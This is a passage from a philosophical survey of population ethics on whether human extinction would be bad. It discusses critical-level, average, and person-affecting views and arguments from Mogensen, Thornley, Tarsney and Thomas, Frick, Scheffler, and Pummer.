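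Animals make it even harder to choose a critical level. Mogensen thinks most wild animals probably fall below any level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, even if their lives are worth living. The world would then be better without those animals, and destroying wildlife would no longer count against humanity. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson have suggested a lower level for species with less integrated lives, falling to zero for creatures that live only in the present. Mogensen objects that this brings back the repugnant conclusion, with ants in place of Nebel's oysters.

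### Lives that last an hour

The preference for long lives matters a great deal if most future minds are digital. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of scanned human brains. Ems are easy to copy, so they make short-lived copies of themselves, called spurs, at the start of a workday. The spurs end or retire when the day is over. They do most of the work, and many of their tasks take an hour of subjective time.

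A woman who lives for eighty years, or about 700,000 hours, might have a lifetime welfare of 60. If each of these spurs lives for one hour, and that hour is as good as an average hour of hers, 700,000 spurs also have a total welfare of 60. On the total view, they add as much value to the world as she does. With a critical level of 20, she adds 40 and they subtract about 14 million. Mogensen points out that a future a total utilitarian might welcome would be a moral catastrophe on the critical-level view.

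The calculation assumes that each spur is a separate person with its own lifetime. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. If they are right, and all 700,000 hours belong to one em, that em has a lifetime welfare of 60 and adds 40. Whether this future is splendid or dreadful would then depend on how to count persons, even though every hour of experience is the same either way. The total view avoids this problem, but the average view doesn't, because hour-long lives would bring the average down almost to zero.

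### Critical ranges

Much of the trouble with critical levels comes from having one sharp boundary. A critical-range view replaces it with a range of levels, and ranks one outcome above another only if it is better at every level in the range. Thornley compares one person at 5 with three people at 2. With a critical level of zero, the population of three is better, by 6 to 5. With a level of 4, the population of one is better, by 1 to −6. If the range includes both levels, neither population is better and they aren't equally good.

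In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga attribute such failures of comparison to how hard it is to say what makes a life valuable and to compare one person's welfare with another's. The range is a version of Broome's neutral range, with an upper limit.

If the critical range runs from 0 to 40, SURVIVAL is better than either extinction, because later lives at 60 lie above the range. If it runs from 20 to 65, SURVIVAL is neither better nor worse than either extinction. A range that starts at a neutral life and stops where lives become clearly worthwhile avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. *Population Ethics* describes this view as less open to severe objections than the others it surveys, but notes that it doesn't imply that billions of wonderful lives are *better* than a vast number of lives barely worth living.

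The greediness Broome complained of remains, at least for lives inside the range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 40 and the trillion later people would have lives at 30. Survival is then no better than SUDDEN DEATH, even though everyone now alive would lose 20 units by dying.

### The people and animals already in the average

So far the averages have covered only people now alive and those who come after them. Greaves argues that the relevant average has to cover everyone who ever lives, and objects to the average view on that basis. Whether it is good to create a person today would then depend partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems absurd.

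It can also change the verdict on extinction. About 100 billion people have already lived and died. The next table adds them to the gloomier version of SURVIVAL, in which later people have lives at 45, using two invented figures for how well past people lived:

| Past people | Average in SURVIVAL | Average in LAST GENERATION |
|---|---|---|
| not counted | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| average of 10 | 41.9 | 13.0 |
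| average of 50 | 45.5 | 50.1 |

Survival is much better than extinction if past lives were poor, because a trillion lives at welfare level 45 would greatly raise the average across human history, but extinction is better if past lives were good.

Tarsney and Thomas prove a general result behind this pattern. Suppose that Z individuals will have existed whatever anyone chooses, with an average welfare of c. They call these individuals the background population. If a choice adds N people with an average of Q, the overall average rises by

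N × (Q − c) / (N + Z)

The numerator is the critical-level formula, with the background average as the critical level. When Z is far larger than any population a choice could add, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the average view ranks the options as that critical-level view does. The same holds for variable-value views, because their curve is nearly flat when the population is huge. Sometimes the background needn't be large. In the table's second row, 1.4 billion past people would have been enough for survival to rank higher.

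The real background population is probably enormous, because most creatures with welfare have not been human. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive at any time and that a tenth of them die each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, that makes 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. For comparison, ten billion people per century for the next billion years would total 10¹⁷.

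Most of these animals were small and died young, so their average welfare may be close to zero. On the average view, any future with average welfare well above zero would then be worth having, even if later people were worse off than people today. Some writers on wild animals fear that the background average is *negative*. If so, the reasoning in Hell Three applies to the actual world, and, as Mogensen notes, human survival could be an improvement even if human lives were slightly worse than nothing.

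Tarsney and Thomas also work out how much the average view would have the present generation sacrifice to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that prevents 10¹⁷ future lives. They assume ten billion people now alive at a welfare of 1, future people at 2, a background at zero and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. From their results one can calculate how large a cut in risk would justify giving up 2 percent of everyone's present welfare:

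| Background population | Cut in risk worth 2 percent of present welfare |
|---|---|
| none | 1 in 100 |
| 10¹³ | about 5 in a million |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in a billion |

With the largest background population, the average view is nearly as demanding as the total view, which is a critical-level view with a level of zero. The middle figure includes only mammals and weights them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so it is cautious for readers who think a mouse should count for much less than a human.

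Life elsewhere could outnumber all of this. The universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part anyone from Earth could ever reach, so if life is common, at least 99 percent of it lies beyond human influence. If most of that life consists of small animals, the conclusion changes little. But if it consists mainly of advanced civilisations whose members average 80, a human future at 60 would lower the average, and extinction would be better on the average view. Nobody knows whether such civilisations exist or how happy their members would be.

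An averagist might prefer to ignore the past and the distant stars and count only those whom present choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that it is easy to see why someone should make the world better, and much harder to see why she should improve her own corner of it while making the whole worse. They also show that two people who both follow this rule can work against each other:

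- Anna chooses first. She must create either one person at 0, who will be dead before Ben chooses, or one person at −1, who will live later.
- Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

If Anna picks the person at 0, Ben no longer counts that person and creates one person at 6, which gives an average of 3 from Anna's position. If she picks the person at −1, Ben creates the three people at 5 to raise the average, which is then 3.5. So Anna picks the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which averages 3.75 for Anna and 5 for Ben.

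Counting the whole background population also creates a problem for the average view, which attracts people partly because it avoids the repugnant conclusion. If a huge number of animals keep the average near zero, the view implies that adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding a smaller number of wonderful ones, which brings the repugnant conclusion back.

The background population also leaves averagists open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy, who can communicate but never meet. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of tiny creatures with almost zero welfare and send proof that they had done so. The averagists would then have to act much as total utilitarians do. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty objection, since almost anyone can be exploited in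 some way.

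## Reasons to prevent extinction other than the happiness of future people

On the views discussed so far, the value of survival depends on how well people and animals fare. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett saw no reason to create people for the sake of their happiness, but he still took what he called a "pro-humanity stand" and hoped that humanity would continue. Many people who hold the neutral view feel the same way. To justify this feeling, they need a reason that doesn't depend on the happiness of the trillion later people in SURVIVAL. The reason must also apply to LAST GENERATION, since almost anyone can object to SUDDEN DEATH on behalf of the 8 billion people who die.

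### Complaints that living people could make

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause existing people psychological trauma.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, and each can object only on her own behalf. The loss of civilisation isn't in itself anyone's complaint. People who are never born have no complaint either, because they never exist to bear the burden of a principle that permits having no children.

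In SUDDEN DEATH, all 8 billion people can object to losing 20 units of lifetime welfare each, whereas nobody can object to LAST GENERATION because everyone is better off. This might be different if people really stopped having children, since those who dreaded being the last humans would have a complaint.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, think contractualists can take more account of possible people than Finneron-Burns does. They object that Finneron-Burns considers only people's interest in avoiding burdens, when people also have an interest in receiving benefits. Drawing on Parfit's last paper, they suggest that a happy life is good for the person who lives it even if never existing wouldn't have been worse for that person. On this view, failing to create someone who would have a happy life withholds that good from them, and perhaps they are owed a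 justification.

This argument may prove too much. Almost any principle affects who will be born, so almost any principle would leave out some possible people, who could reject it for that reason. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that claims to existence can be weaker than the claims of people who exist anyway.

But weakening these claims creates a problem for a theory that compares objections one person at a time. Suppose, as before, that a unit of welfare in a created life counts 1/375 as much as a unit for someone already alive. Each possible person's 60 units then give them a claim worth 0.16 of a unit, against the one unit that each living person gives up in SURVIVAL. If claims can't be added across people, even a trillion of these don't outweigh one living person's claim. A weight above 1/60 would make each possible person's claim the stronger one, but then a couple who would lose only one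 unit by having a child would owe it to the child to have it. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that nothing in their argument could force a contractualist to change her mind.

### Projects that need successors

Samuel Scheffler argues that extinction would deprive living people of something even if it shortened nobody's life. As Handfield explains the idea in *A good exit*, if people learned that humanity would soon die out, many would find that their ordinary activities had lost some of their point, because the value of those activities depends on other people valuing similar things later. For example, a woman who has spent thirty years breeding a blight-resistant chestnut would lose a lot if nobody were going to be around to plant it. James Lenman compares this kind of loss to the dismay of someone who has planned on having children and discovers that she can't.

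A utilitarian can accept this reason because it concerns the welfare of existing people, but its implications depend on what welfare is. If only experiences matter, the loss is the gloom people feel about extinction, and nobody feels any in SUDDEN DEATH because nobody sees the end coming. If people's lives go better when their projects succeed or their preferences are satisfied, the loss occurs whether or not anyone knows about it.

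However, this can't show that LAST GENERATION is worse than SURVIVAL. The 51 units each living person has in LAST GENERATION already account for any loss of meaning, so the pill must have made up for that loss. Scheffler does give us a reason to doubt that a real last generation would do so well. If each person lost 10 units from having no successors and nothing made up for it, the total loss would be 80 billion units, half the harm of SUDDEN DEATH.

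Handfield considers this the most powerful reason for prolonging the species. But the stars will eventually go out, so some generation has to be the last, and Lenman remarks that from an impersonal standpoint it isn't obvious why it matters *when* this misfortune happens. Handfield replies that there is always a person-affecting reason for delay. If humanity were going to end with its hundredth generation, adding a 101st would rescue the hundredth generation's projects. The 101st would then suffer the same loss, but its members would otherwise never have existed, so on a person-affecting view the delay doesn't make them worse off.

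This reasoning always favours one more generation, even though delaying extinction never removes the loss. It would favour another generation even if its members' lives were dreadful, and Handfield admits that person-affecting reasons are notoriously insensitive to such suffering.

### Keeping what is valuable

Frick's answer in *On the survival of humanity* applies fully to LAST GENERATION. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a natural wonder is. This value comes from humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and someone who appreciates it properly will want humanity to last. His view fits the feelings of many people, who want humanity to continue for ages but don't particularly want the Earth to hold as many people as possible at any one time.

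Mogensen connects this with the conservatism of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping existing valuable things even when something better could replace them. Such a conservative would presumably regret humanity's replacement by very different artificial minds, however happy they were. Accepting this bias requires thinking that something besides welfare matters. As Mogensen points out, a consequentialist who thinks so can rank outcomes partly by how long valuable things last.

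He nonetheless thinks the argument supports survival less than its defenders claim. Greedy neutrality may cancel the value of humanity along with that of everything else. Humanity may also not be a suitable object for this attitude, because Cohen wanted to conserve only things that are valuable on the whole, which excludes unjust institutions even if they have some good features. A future with so much suffering that a total utilitarian would prefer extinction would suggest that humanity isn't valuable on the whole either. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended".

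Conservatives also have their own reason to think badly of humans. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been dying out at least as fast as species did in the five great mass extinctions, and losses on the same scale could follow within three centuries. Writers on AI worry that humans could become as vulnerable to superintelligent machines as other species are to humans. Mogensen observes that humans already pose this kind of threat to the rest of the living world.

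Nozick's point isn't very persuasive, since the victims of the Holocaust and the people who hid them were human too. The ecological objection is harder to answer. Anyone who wants to preserve valuable things because they already exist has to explain why humanity should take precedence over the thousands of species it is destroying.

Beard and Kaczmarek broadly agree with Frick that humanity matters in itself, but they think later lives can have value too. Frick supports the neutral view partly by citing Broome's observation that road-safety planners ignore the descendants of the people they save. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that planners also ignore descendants who will be miserable, even though the neutral view would count them. They suggest that planners leave out both groups because nobody can predict how these lives will go. Similarly, people who deny that anyone has a duty to have children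 may be defending a parent's right to choose, which is compatible with thinking that happy lives have value.

### Work left undone

Bennett thought "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", partly because humanity has begun long-term projects it hasn't finished. He regarded this as only a personal preference. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn it into a reason that others could share.

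Knutzen distinguishes the value of making progress in an activity (progress-value) from the value of continuing it (perpetuation-value). Some activities, such as art, are worth continuing but have no final goal. Science does have one, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can bring that goal closer. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one kind of stone tool to the next, but people went from discovering cells to editing genes in only a few centuries. A culture that never changed again could satisfy Scheffler's concern that valued things should last, but Knutzen thinks it also matters that humanity gets further with what it has started.

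Only some unfinished tasks could be reasons to prevent human extinction. Knutzen argues that feeding the hungry may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but that hunger gives nobody a reason to prolong the species, because without people there would be no hunger. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason.

To test whether the value of cultural progress is separate from welfare, Knutzen compares a long future in which culture stagnates with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the long future contains more welfare in total, but the short one seems more meaningful. A critic could compare cultural progress to people forming a chain of lights that would make a beautiful pattern from space, where nobody will ever see it. Knutzen concedes that the chain of lights would be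 pointless but thinks science is different, because people take part in it, care about it and find meaning in it.

A utilitarian can therefore count the joy of discovery and the frustration of scientists whose work stops early, but not the further value Knutzen has in mind. That value would be a reason against both LAST GENERATION and SUDDEN DEATH, but it would no longer be one if humanity ever finished the work. Parfit's thousand-year people might complete much of it, and the more they completed, the less there would be to regret when they died.

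People who want humanity to survive for the sake of art and science, as Parfit describes, face a similar limit, because achievements may not add up as happiness does. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now* in 1979 and turned to making wine. If the average standard matters, a long future of mediocre work could make human history a lesser achievement. Humanity could also eventually run short of new things to achieve, which matters if, as the philosopher Thomas Hurka holds, the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is worth the most and repetitions are worth less and less.

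### Debts to the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong the people in earlier generations who gave up lives, limbs and livelihoods for the good of posterity. Their sacrifices would be less worthwhile if posterity ended. *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, also by Kaczmarek and Beard, restates the principle behind this argument. If someone goes beyond her duty at great cost to herself, reasonably judging that this will enable others to achieve a greater good, they wrong her if they then fail to promote that good. On this principle, we can wrong the dead without making them worse off.

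The debt would count against LAST GENERATION as well as SUDDEN DEATH. Most utilitarians can't accept the debt in this form, because wronging someone without making anyone worse off doesn't reduce welfare. A utilitarian who counts the preferences of the dead could accept something similar if people in the past wanted humanity to last.

Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. A soldier might have died in 1944 so that children could grow up free. Those children did grow up free, and many of them are now great-grandparents. It's hard to say whether the benefits of his sacrifice have already been realised, or whether that also requires the children's descendants to keep having children for ever.

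She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that existence is an important benefit. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to combine the argument with the neutral view. If a further generation makes the soldier's death more worthwhile because its members benefit from existing, then happy lives count, contrary to the neutral view. If existing isn't a benefit, it is much less clear what good the last generation would be wasting.

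### Fanciullo's sliding scale

Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that the appeals to humanity's value and to past sacrifices share a weakness. Their defenders think survival has value in addition to the welfare of later people, but they don't want humanity to continue however bad people's lives become. Scheffler and Frick want humanity to flourish, and Kaczmarek and Beard require later lives to be worth living. At some point, then, bad lives must outweigh the additional value, but it is unclear where that point is.

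Suppose humanity either dies out through childlessness or has a trillion more people, each with a lifetime welfare of −0.1. Fanciullo expects everyone to prefer extinction to that future, but to prefer survival if each of those people would instead have a welfare of 0.1. If we start with the good future and lower one life at a time from 0.1 to −0.1, total welfare reaches zero when half the lives are bad and falls just below zero when one more becomes bad.

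If the additional value disappears when the total is negative, it affects whether survival is better than extinction only when later welfare adds up to exactly zero. Fanciullo concludes that such a value is too slight to be worth positing. If the value can outweigh some net misery, it must have a particular size. A value of 20 billion units, for example, would make survival better than extinction as long as fewer than 60 percent of the lives were bad, but it's hard to see what could justify a threshold of 60 percent rather than 55 or 75.

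A defender could say that over part of the scale, neither outcome is better and the two aren't equally good, as with the choice facing Sartre's student. Fanciullo replies that extinction must still become better at some point further down the scale, and that any choice of that point is just as arbitrary. This problem doesn't arise if only the welfare of later lives counts.

The first part of this argument is mistaken because a value can be large even if it rarely changes the ranking. Suppose humanity's survival is worth 100 billion units whenever later people have non-negative total welfare, and nothing otherwise. This would almost never change whether survival ranks above extinction, but it could greatly increase how much people should give up to survive. The real drawback is that lowering one person's welfare from 0.1 to −0.1 could remove all 100 billion units.

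The charge of arbitrariness also applies to values unrelated to extinction. Nobody can say exactly how much pain we would have to prevent to justify breaking a promise, but few people conclude that promises don't matter. Fanciullo accepts that the additional values may be real and that we may not know how much they weigh. The simpler alternative counts happy lives as improvements, so someone who turned to these reasons because she holds the neutral view can't adopt it.

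### How much these reasons weigh

Hardly any of these reasons grow in proportion to the number of later people. Scheffler's depends mainly on the people alive near the time of extinction. Frick values the survival of humanity, which could survive as a few million people just as well as a trillion. A much larger population might finish its science sooner, but it would have no more science to finish. Even if everyone now alive in SURVIVAL lost half their lifetime welfare because no one would come after them, the loss would be 0.2 trillion units, compared with 60 trillion for the later lives on the total view. Knutzen doesn't say how much weight meaning has, and allows that welfare might almost always outweigh it.

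Parfit claimed that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war. But killing the last 1 percent causes 7.84 billion fewer deaths than killing the first 99 percent. If later happiness doesn't count, the end of humanity must itself be as bad as 7.84 billion early deaths, or about 157 billion units at 20 units per death, to make the two differences equal. It would have to be far worse still to make Parfit's claim true. Someone could value humanity or its science that highly, but none of these arguments shows that they should.

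The infertility pill is an easier test, because the living lose only 8 billion units in total if humanity survives. A person who cares much at all about humanity, its unfinished work or its debts could reasonably think survival is worth that loss. But if she also holds the neutral view, greedy neutrality may still prevent her from concluding that SURVIVAL is the better outcome.

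## Can one consistently give no weight to creating happy people?

Greedy neutrality is a problem for ranking outcomes, but Broome left open a claim about conduct: if nobody else gains or loses, we may create a person who would have a good life, but we don't have to. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley defines person-affecting views by this claim and argues that they all fail.

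### The girl who could have waited

Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. She is too young to look after it well, so it has a hard life, though one worth living. If she had waited until she was 21, she could have given her child a much better start. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham gives the girl a welfare level of 10 either way, and the child 5 if she has it now and 10 if she waits.

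Most people think a 14-year-old girl who wants a child should wait, for her child's sake. But if she waited seven years, the child would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. The child she has at 14 loses nothing by her decision, because he would never have existed if she had waited. The non-identity problem is that her choice seems wrong even though it is worse for nobody.

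The same problem arises if a policy changes which trillion people live later in SURVIVAL and leaves them at 10 instead of 60. The policy makes none of them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

On narrow person-affecting views, it is permissible to create a worse-off person instead of a different, better-off one, so the girl may have her child now. On wide views, anyone who is going to create one of two people must create the better-off one, even if creating nobody would also be permissible. The narrow answer once looked like a decisive objection to narrow views, but a growing number of philosophers accept it. In *Couldn't Be Happier*, Fischer (2025) raises a worry about the opposing intuition that there is moral reason to create the person with the great life rather than the one with the good life. Thornley therefore looks for a case that is harder for people who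 accept the narrow answer.

### Adding an option that nobody should choose

Thornley calls his case Expanded Non-Identity:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| AMY ALONE | 1 | never exists |
| BOBBY ALONE | never exists | 100 |
| BOTH | 10 | 10 |

On a narrow view, we may choose either of the other two options if BOTH isn't available. Thornley thinks that a narrow theorist can't give a plausible answer about which options we may choose once BOTH is available.

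If AMY ALONE is still permissible, we may give Amy a life at 1 when we could have given her 10 in a world where Bobby, the only other person, has an equally good life. A defender might point out that BOTH harms Bobby, who could have had 100, but that is a reason to prefer BOBBY ALONE, and hardly a reason to prefer an option in which he doesn't exist.

If instead BOTH is permissible, then we may take 90 units from Bobby to create Amy with a mediocre life. The total view would forbid this, because BOBBY ALONE has a total of 100 and BOTH has only 20, even though critics often complain that the total view sacrifices particular people to make room for more.

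If only BOBBY ALONE is permissible, then adding the option BOTH makes it wrong to choose AMY ALONE, even though choosing BOTH is also wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who was offered apple or blueberry pie and ordered apple. When the waiter came back and said there was also cherry, Morgenbesser switched to blueberry.

This last verdict is probably the easiest to accept, since new options often change what people ought to do. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a rescue that would require a great sacrifice from the rescuer. She may decline to help. But if she could save both Albert and Betty with the same sacrifice as saving Albert, it would be wrong to save only Albert. The comparison is imperfect, though, because she may save both people, whereas BOTH is an option she should reject.

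A principle in Roberts's 2025 paper allows the verdict. Under this principle, an outcome is worse than another only if someone in it is worse off than she would have been in some available outcome, which need not be either of the two being compared. Once BOTH is available, Amy could have had 10, so her loss can count against AMY ALONE even in a comparison with BOBBY ALONE. Thornley would object that switching to BOBBY ALONE doesn't benefit Amy, since it would mean that she never has her good life.

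He also raises the case of a couple who could have twins and must divide their attention between them, so that one twin has 100 and the other 99. Whichever way they divide it, one twin could have done better. If that loss counts against having twins, and the twins' happiness counts for nothing, the couple should have no children. Roberts can avoid this conclusion because she gives only a necessary condition for one outcome to be worse than another. She still needs to explain why Amy's loss is enough to condemn AMY ALONE when a twin's loss isn't enough to condemn having twins.

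### Matching people who are not the same

Wide views avoid this problem because they already count AMY ALONE as wrong when the only alternative is BOBBY ALONE. Meacham's theory, for example, measures how far each person in an outcome falls short of the best life available to her, and the right option is the one with the smallest total shortfall. A miserable person falls short because never existing counts as zero when we work out the best life available to her, but people who never exist add nothing to the total.

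So far this is a narrow view. Meacham makes it wide by pairing as many people as possible across outcomes, even if they aren't the same people. People who already exist are paired with themselves, and the rest are paired in whichever way makes the shortfall smallest. The girl's two possible children then form a pair, so having a child now involves a shortfall of 5 and waiting involves none. The theory also avoids the repugnant conclusion. If ten people could live at 100, choosing a vast population at 1 instead involves a shortfall of 99 for each of ten people, 990 in total. Meacham grants that critics might call the theory only "person-affecting-ish".

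Thornley's case against wide views, Two-Shot Non-Identity, splits the choice between Amy and Bobby in two. We first decide whether to create Amy at 1. Later, when that decision can no longer be changed, we decide whether to create Bobby at 100. Taken separately, each choice is optional on any person-affecting view. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as in AMY ALONE, and wide views imply that choosing AMY ALONE is wrong when BOBBY ALONE is the alternative.

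A wide theorist could say that the sequence is permissible. Thornley then imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby's existence. On this view, we may pull one and then the other. But if somebody ties the levers together, so that we must pull both or neither, pulling both becomes wrong, although it has the same effects on Amy and Bobby. Meacham's theory seems to have this implication, because once Amy exists she is her own partner, and nobody falls short if we don't create Bobby. Calling the sequence permissible also threatens the verdict about the 14-year-old. She could have one child now and another at 21, so if she has only the first, she seems to have done nothing wrong.

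Or the theorist could say that the sequence is wrong. Then whether a friend should have a baby would depend on her past. If she already has a child whose life is worse than the baby's would be, she must have the baby. If she once declined to have a child who would have been happier than the baby, she must not have the baby, however wonderful its life would be.

Perhaps what matters is whether she foresaw the later choice, or what she intended. Thornley argues that no such compromise can succeed:

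- With the levers tied together, pulling both is wrong on any wide view.
- If tying them makes no moral difference, pulling both one after the other is also wrong, so someone who has pulled the left lever must not pull the right one.
- If past choices make no difference either, nobody may ever pull the right lever.
- But pulling the right lever is simply declining to create Bobby, which is permissible on every person-affecting view.

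The philosopher Olle Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers matters because it removes two options, creating both people and creating neither. Thornley replies with a case that has four buttons, one each for creating Amy alone, Bobby alone, both, or neither. Risberg's suggestion implies that we may press the button for Amy alone even when the button for Bobby alone is right beside it, and few people drawn to wide views would accept that.

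A better answer is that past choices do matter, as they do elsewhere in ethics. Someone who made a promise last year may have to do something today that would otherwise be optional. But she owes that to the person she promised. In Thornley's case, Amy's life will go the same way whatever we do next, and Bobby's would be just as good whatever we did before, so it is hard to say for whose sake the earlier choice matters. This is a real problem, though some people will find it easier to accept than a duty to create happy people.

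Thornley thinks there is such a duty when all else is equal. He adds that this plausibly means individuals and governments should do more to reduce the risk of human extinction this century, because on many of the remaining views happy future generations are a strong additional reason to do so. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, which he wrote as EJT (2024), says that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, is probably spending far too much on existential risk if person-affecting views are true and far too little if they are false.

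The dilemma alone doesn't establish this conclusion, because the duty could rest on a reason as weak as the one McMahan describes. A reason that weak matters much for extinction only if it adds up across people.

### Anna divides

Person-affecting views also attract people because they seem less demanding. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, imagines that 8 billion people, all set to live wonderful lives, could accept lives barely worth living to raise the chance of a future with 10¹⁷ wonderful lives. Otherwise humanity ends within a century. On the total view, they must make the sacrifice even if it raises that chance only minutely. Thornley puts the smallest increase that would require it at about 8 in 10 million, but his own figures give 8 in 100 million. On a person-affecting view, they needn't make the sacrifice even if it is certain to work.

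Thornley thinks this advantage is largely illusory, and his argument uses a case in which one person becomes two. A surgeon can divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact copy of her body. The two people, Lefty and Righty, would have all her memories, and her stream of consciousness would continue unbroken into both. Without the operation, Anna's life has a welfare level of 80. With it, she has a welfare level of 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty then have 100 each.

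If the two people who each have half of Anna's brain after the operation are new people whose happiness counts for nothing, then the only effect that counts is that Anna loses 10 units. But if only the left half had survived, the operation would clearly have been good for her, and it is hard to see how it could become bad because the right half survived too. Counting the happiness of only one of the two people would be arbitrary, since the halves are alike.

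We might give Lefty and Righty half weight each. Suppose that Anna has 10 before the split, and Lefty and Righty have 60 each afterwards. With half weights this comes to 70, which is less than the 80 she would have without the split. Suppose instead that Lefty has 90 after the split and Righty has 10. Lefty's life alone makes this split better for Anna than no split, and Righty's good life doesn't make it worse. The split with 60 each is more equal and has a higher total, so it seems better still. It must then be better for Anna than no split, but half weights imply that it is worse.

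The remaining option is to count both of them in full. But suppose people reproduced a little like amoebae, dividing every 70 years, with one half dying soon after and the other living another 70 years. The 10¹⁷ wonderful lives would then be continuations of people now alive. A person-affecting theorist who adds up welfare and multiplies it by its probability would have to demand the same sacrifice for the same tiny chance.

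In an online comment on Thornley's argument, one reader suggested declining weights. The happiest branch counts in full, the next counts r times as much (where r is less than 1), the next r², and so on. Together, the branches can then never count for more than 1/(1 − r) times the happiest one, however many there are, which limits how much people would have to give up for their future branches. But if r is a half, the unequal split is worth 105 to Anna and the equal one only 100, which means rejecting a step that seemed obvious. Thornley's general reply is that any rule that limits the demands of a person-affecting view could also limit those of an impersonal view if applied to everyone's welfare.

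This suggests that the total view is demanding because it involves adding up welfare and gambling on tiny probabilities, regardless of whose welfare it is. But nobody has ever divided like Anna, though the copied minds Hanson imagines might. For ordinary human beings, person-affecting views do require less for the sake of future generations.

### Good lives that justify without requiring

Pummer develops the fallback position, which judges conduct instead of ranking outcomes. He argues that some reasons require an act and others only permit it. If a boulder is about to crush a stranger, you have a strong requiring reason to save him. If you can save him only by putting your own legs in the boulder's path, the injury you would suffer gives you a permitting reason not to, so you may either save him or refuse.

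On Pummer's view, the suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it. The happiness gives us only a permitting reason to create it, which can stop the suffering from making the act wrong. We may therefore create Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, but we don't have to. We may also populate a distant planet with billions of very happy people and one slightly miserable person, so Pummer avoids Holtug's conclusion that a little misery is enough to make extinction preferable. He accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, but denies that any of it comes from the happiness of possible people.

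This also gives Pummer a partial solution to the non-identity problem. If we could instead create Bobby, with 60 years of happiness and no suffering, it would be wrong to create Amy, because her suffering counts against it and she would have no more happiness than Bobby to make up for it. In the same way, Pummer thinks we must cut carbon emissions if the different people who live two centuries from now would suffer less. But if neither Amy nor Bobby would suffer, we may create either, even if Amy would have 40 years of happiness and Bobby 60. Pummer suspects that people who object are picturing some suffering in Amy's life.

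His theory doesn't avoid the problem in Expanded Non-Identity. If nobody in that case suffers, AMY ALONE is wrong because Amy could have had 10, and BOTH is wrong because Bobby could have had 100. Only BOBBY ALONE is permissible, which repeats Morgenbesser's pattern.

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, also lets happy lives justify a choice without requiring it, but he looks at how good each life is as a whole. In Thomas's talk on the paper, Adam, who stands for the present generation, can have 10 units of welfare alone, or 9 alongside three future people with good lives. On hard views, creating them is wrong because it makes Adam worse off. On soft views, their happiness can justify his loss, so either choice is permissible. The infertility pill gives each living person one extra unit, so people must take it on a hard view but may refuse it on a soft view.

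Thomas admits that such views don't produce a ranking. In his version of the mere addition paradox, Adam can live alone with welfare 100, live with two others at 105 each, or live at 95 while the two others have 125 each. We ought to choose the second option over the first, since it is better for Adam, and the third over the second, since the same people have more welfare in total. Yet we may choose the first over the third. Thomas deals with such cycles using methods from voting theory, because majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

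### When the outcome is uncertain

People usually state the procreation asymmetry for lives that are certain to be good or certain to be bad. But nobody knows in advance whether a child's life will be good or bad, let alone the lives of a trillion later people. Thomas therefore asks how the asymmetry should apply to risky choices, and finds that the obvious answers fail.

One answer is to minimise expected harm. Suppose Eve, if created, will have a wellbeing of 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge. The tiny chance of a bad life is an expected harm, and her probable happiness counts for nothing, so it would be wrong to create her. Any child might turn out to be miserable, so this rule implies that it would be wrong to have children at all.

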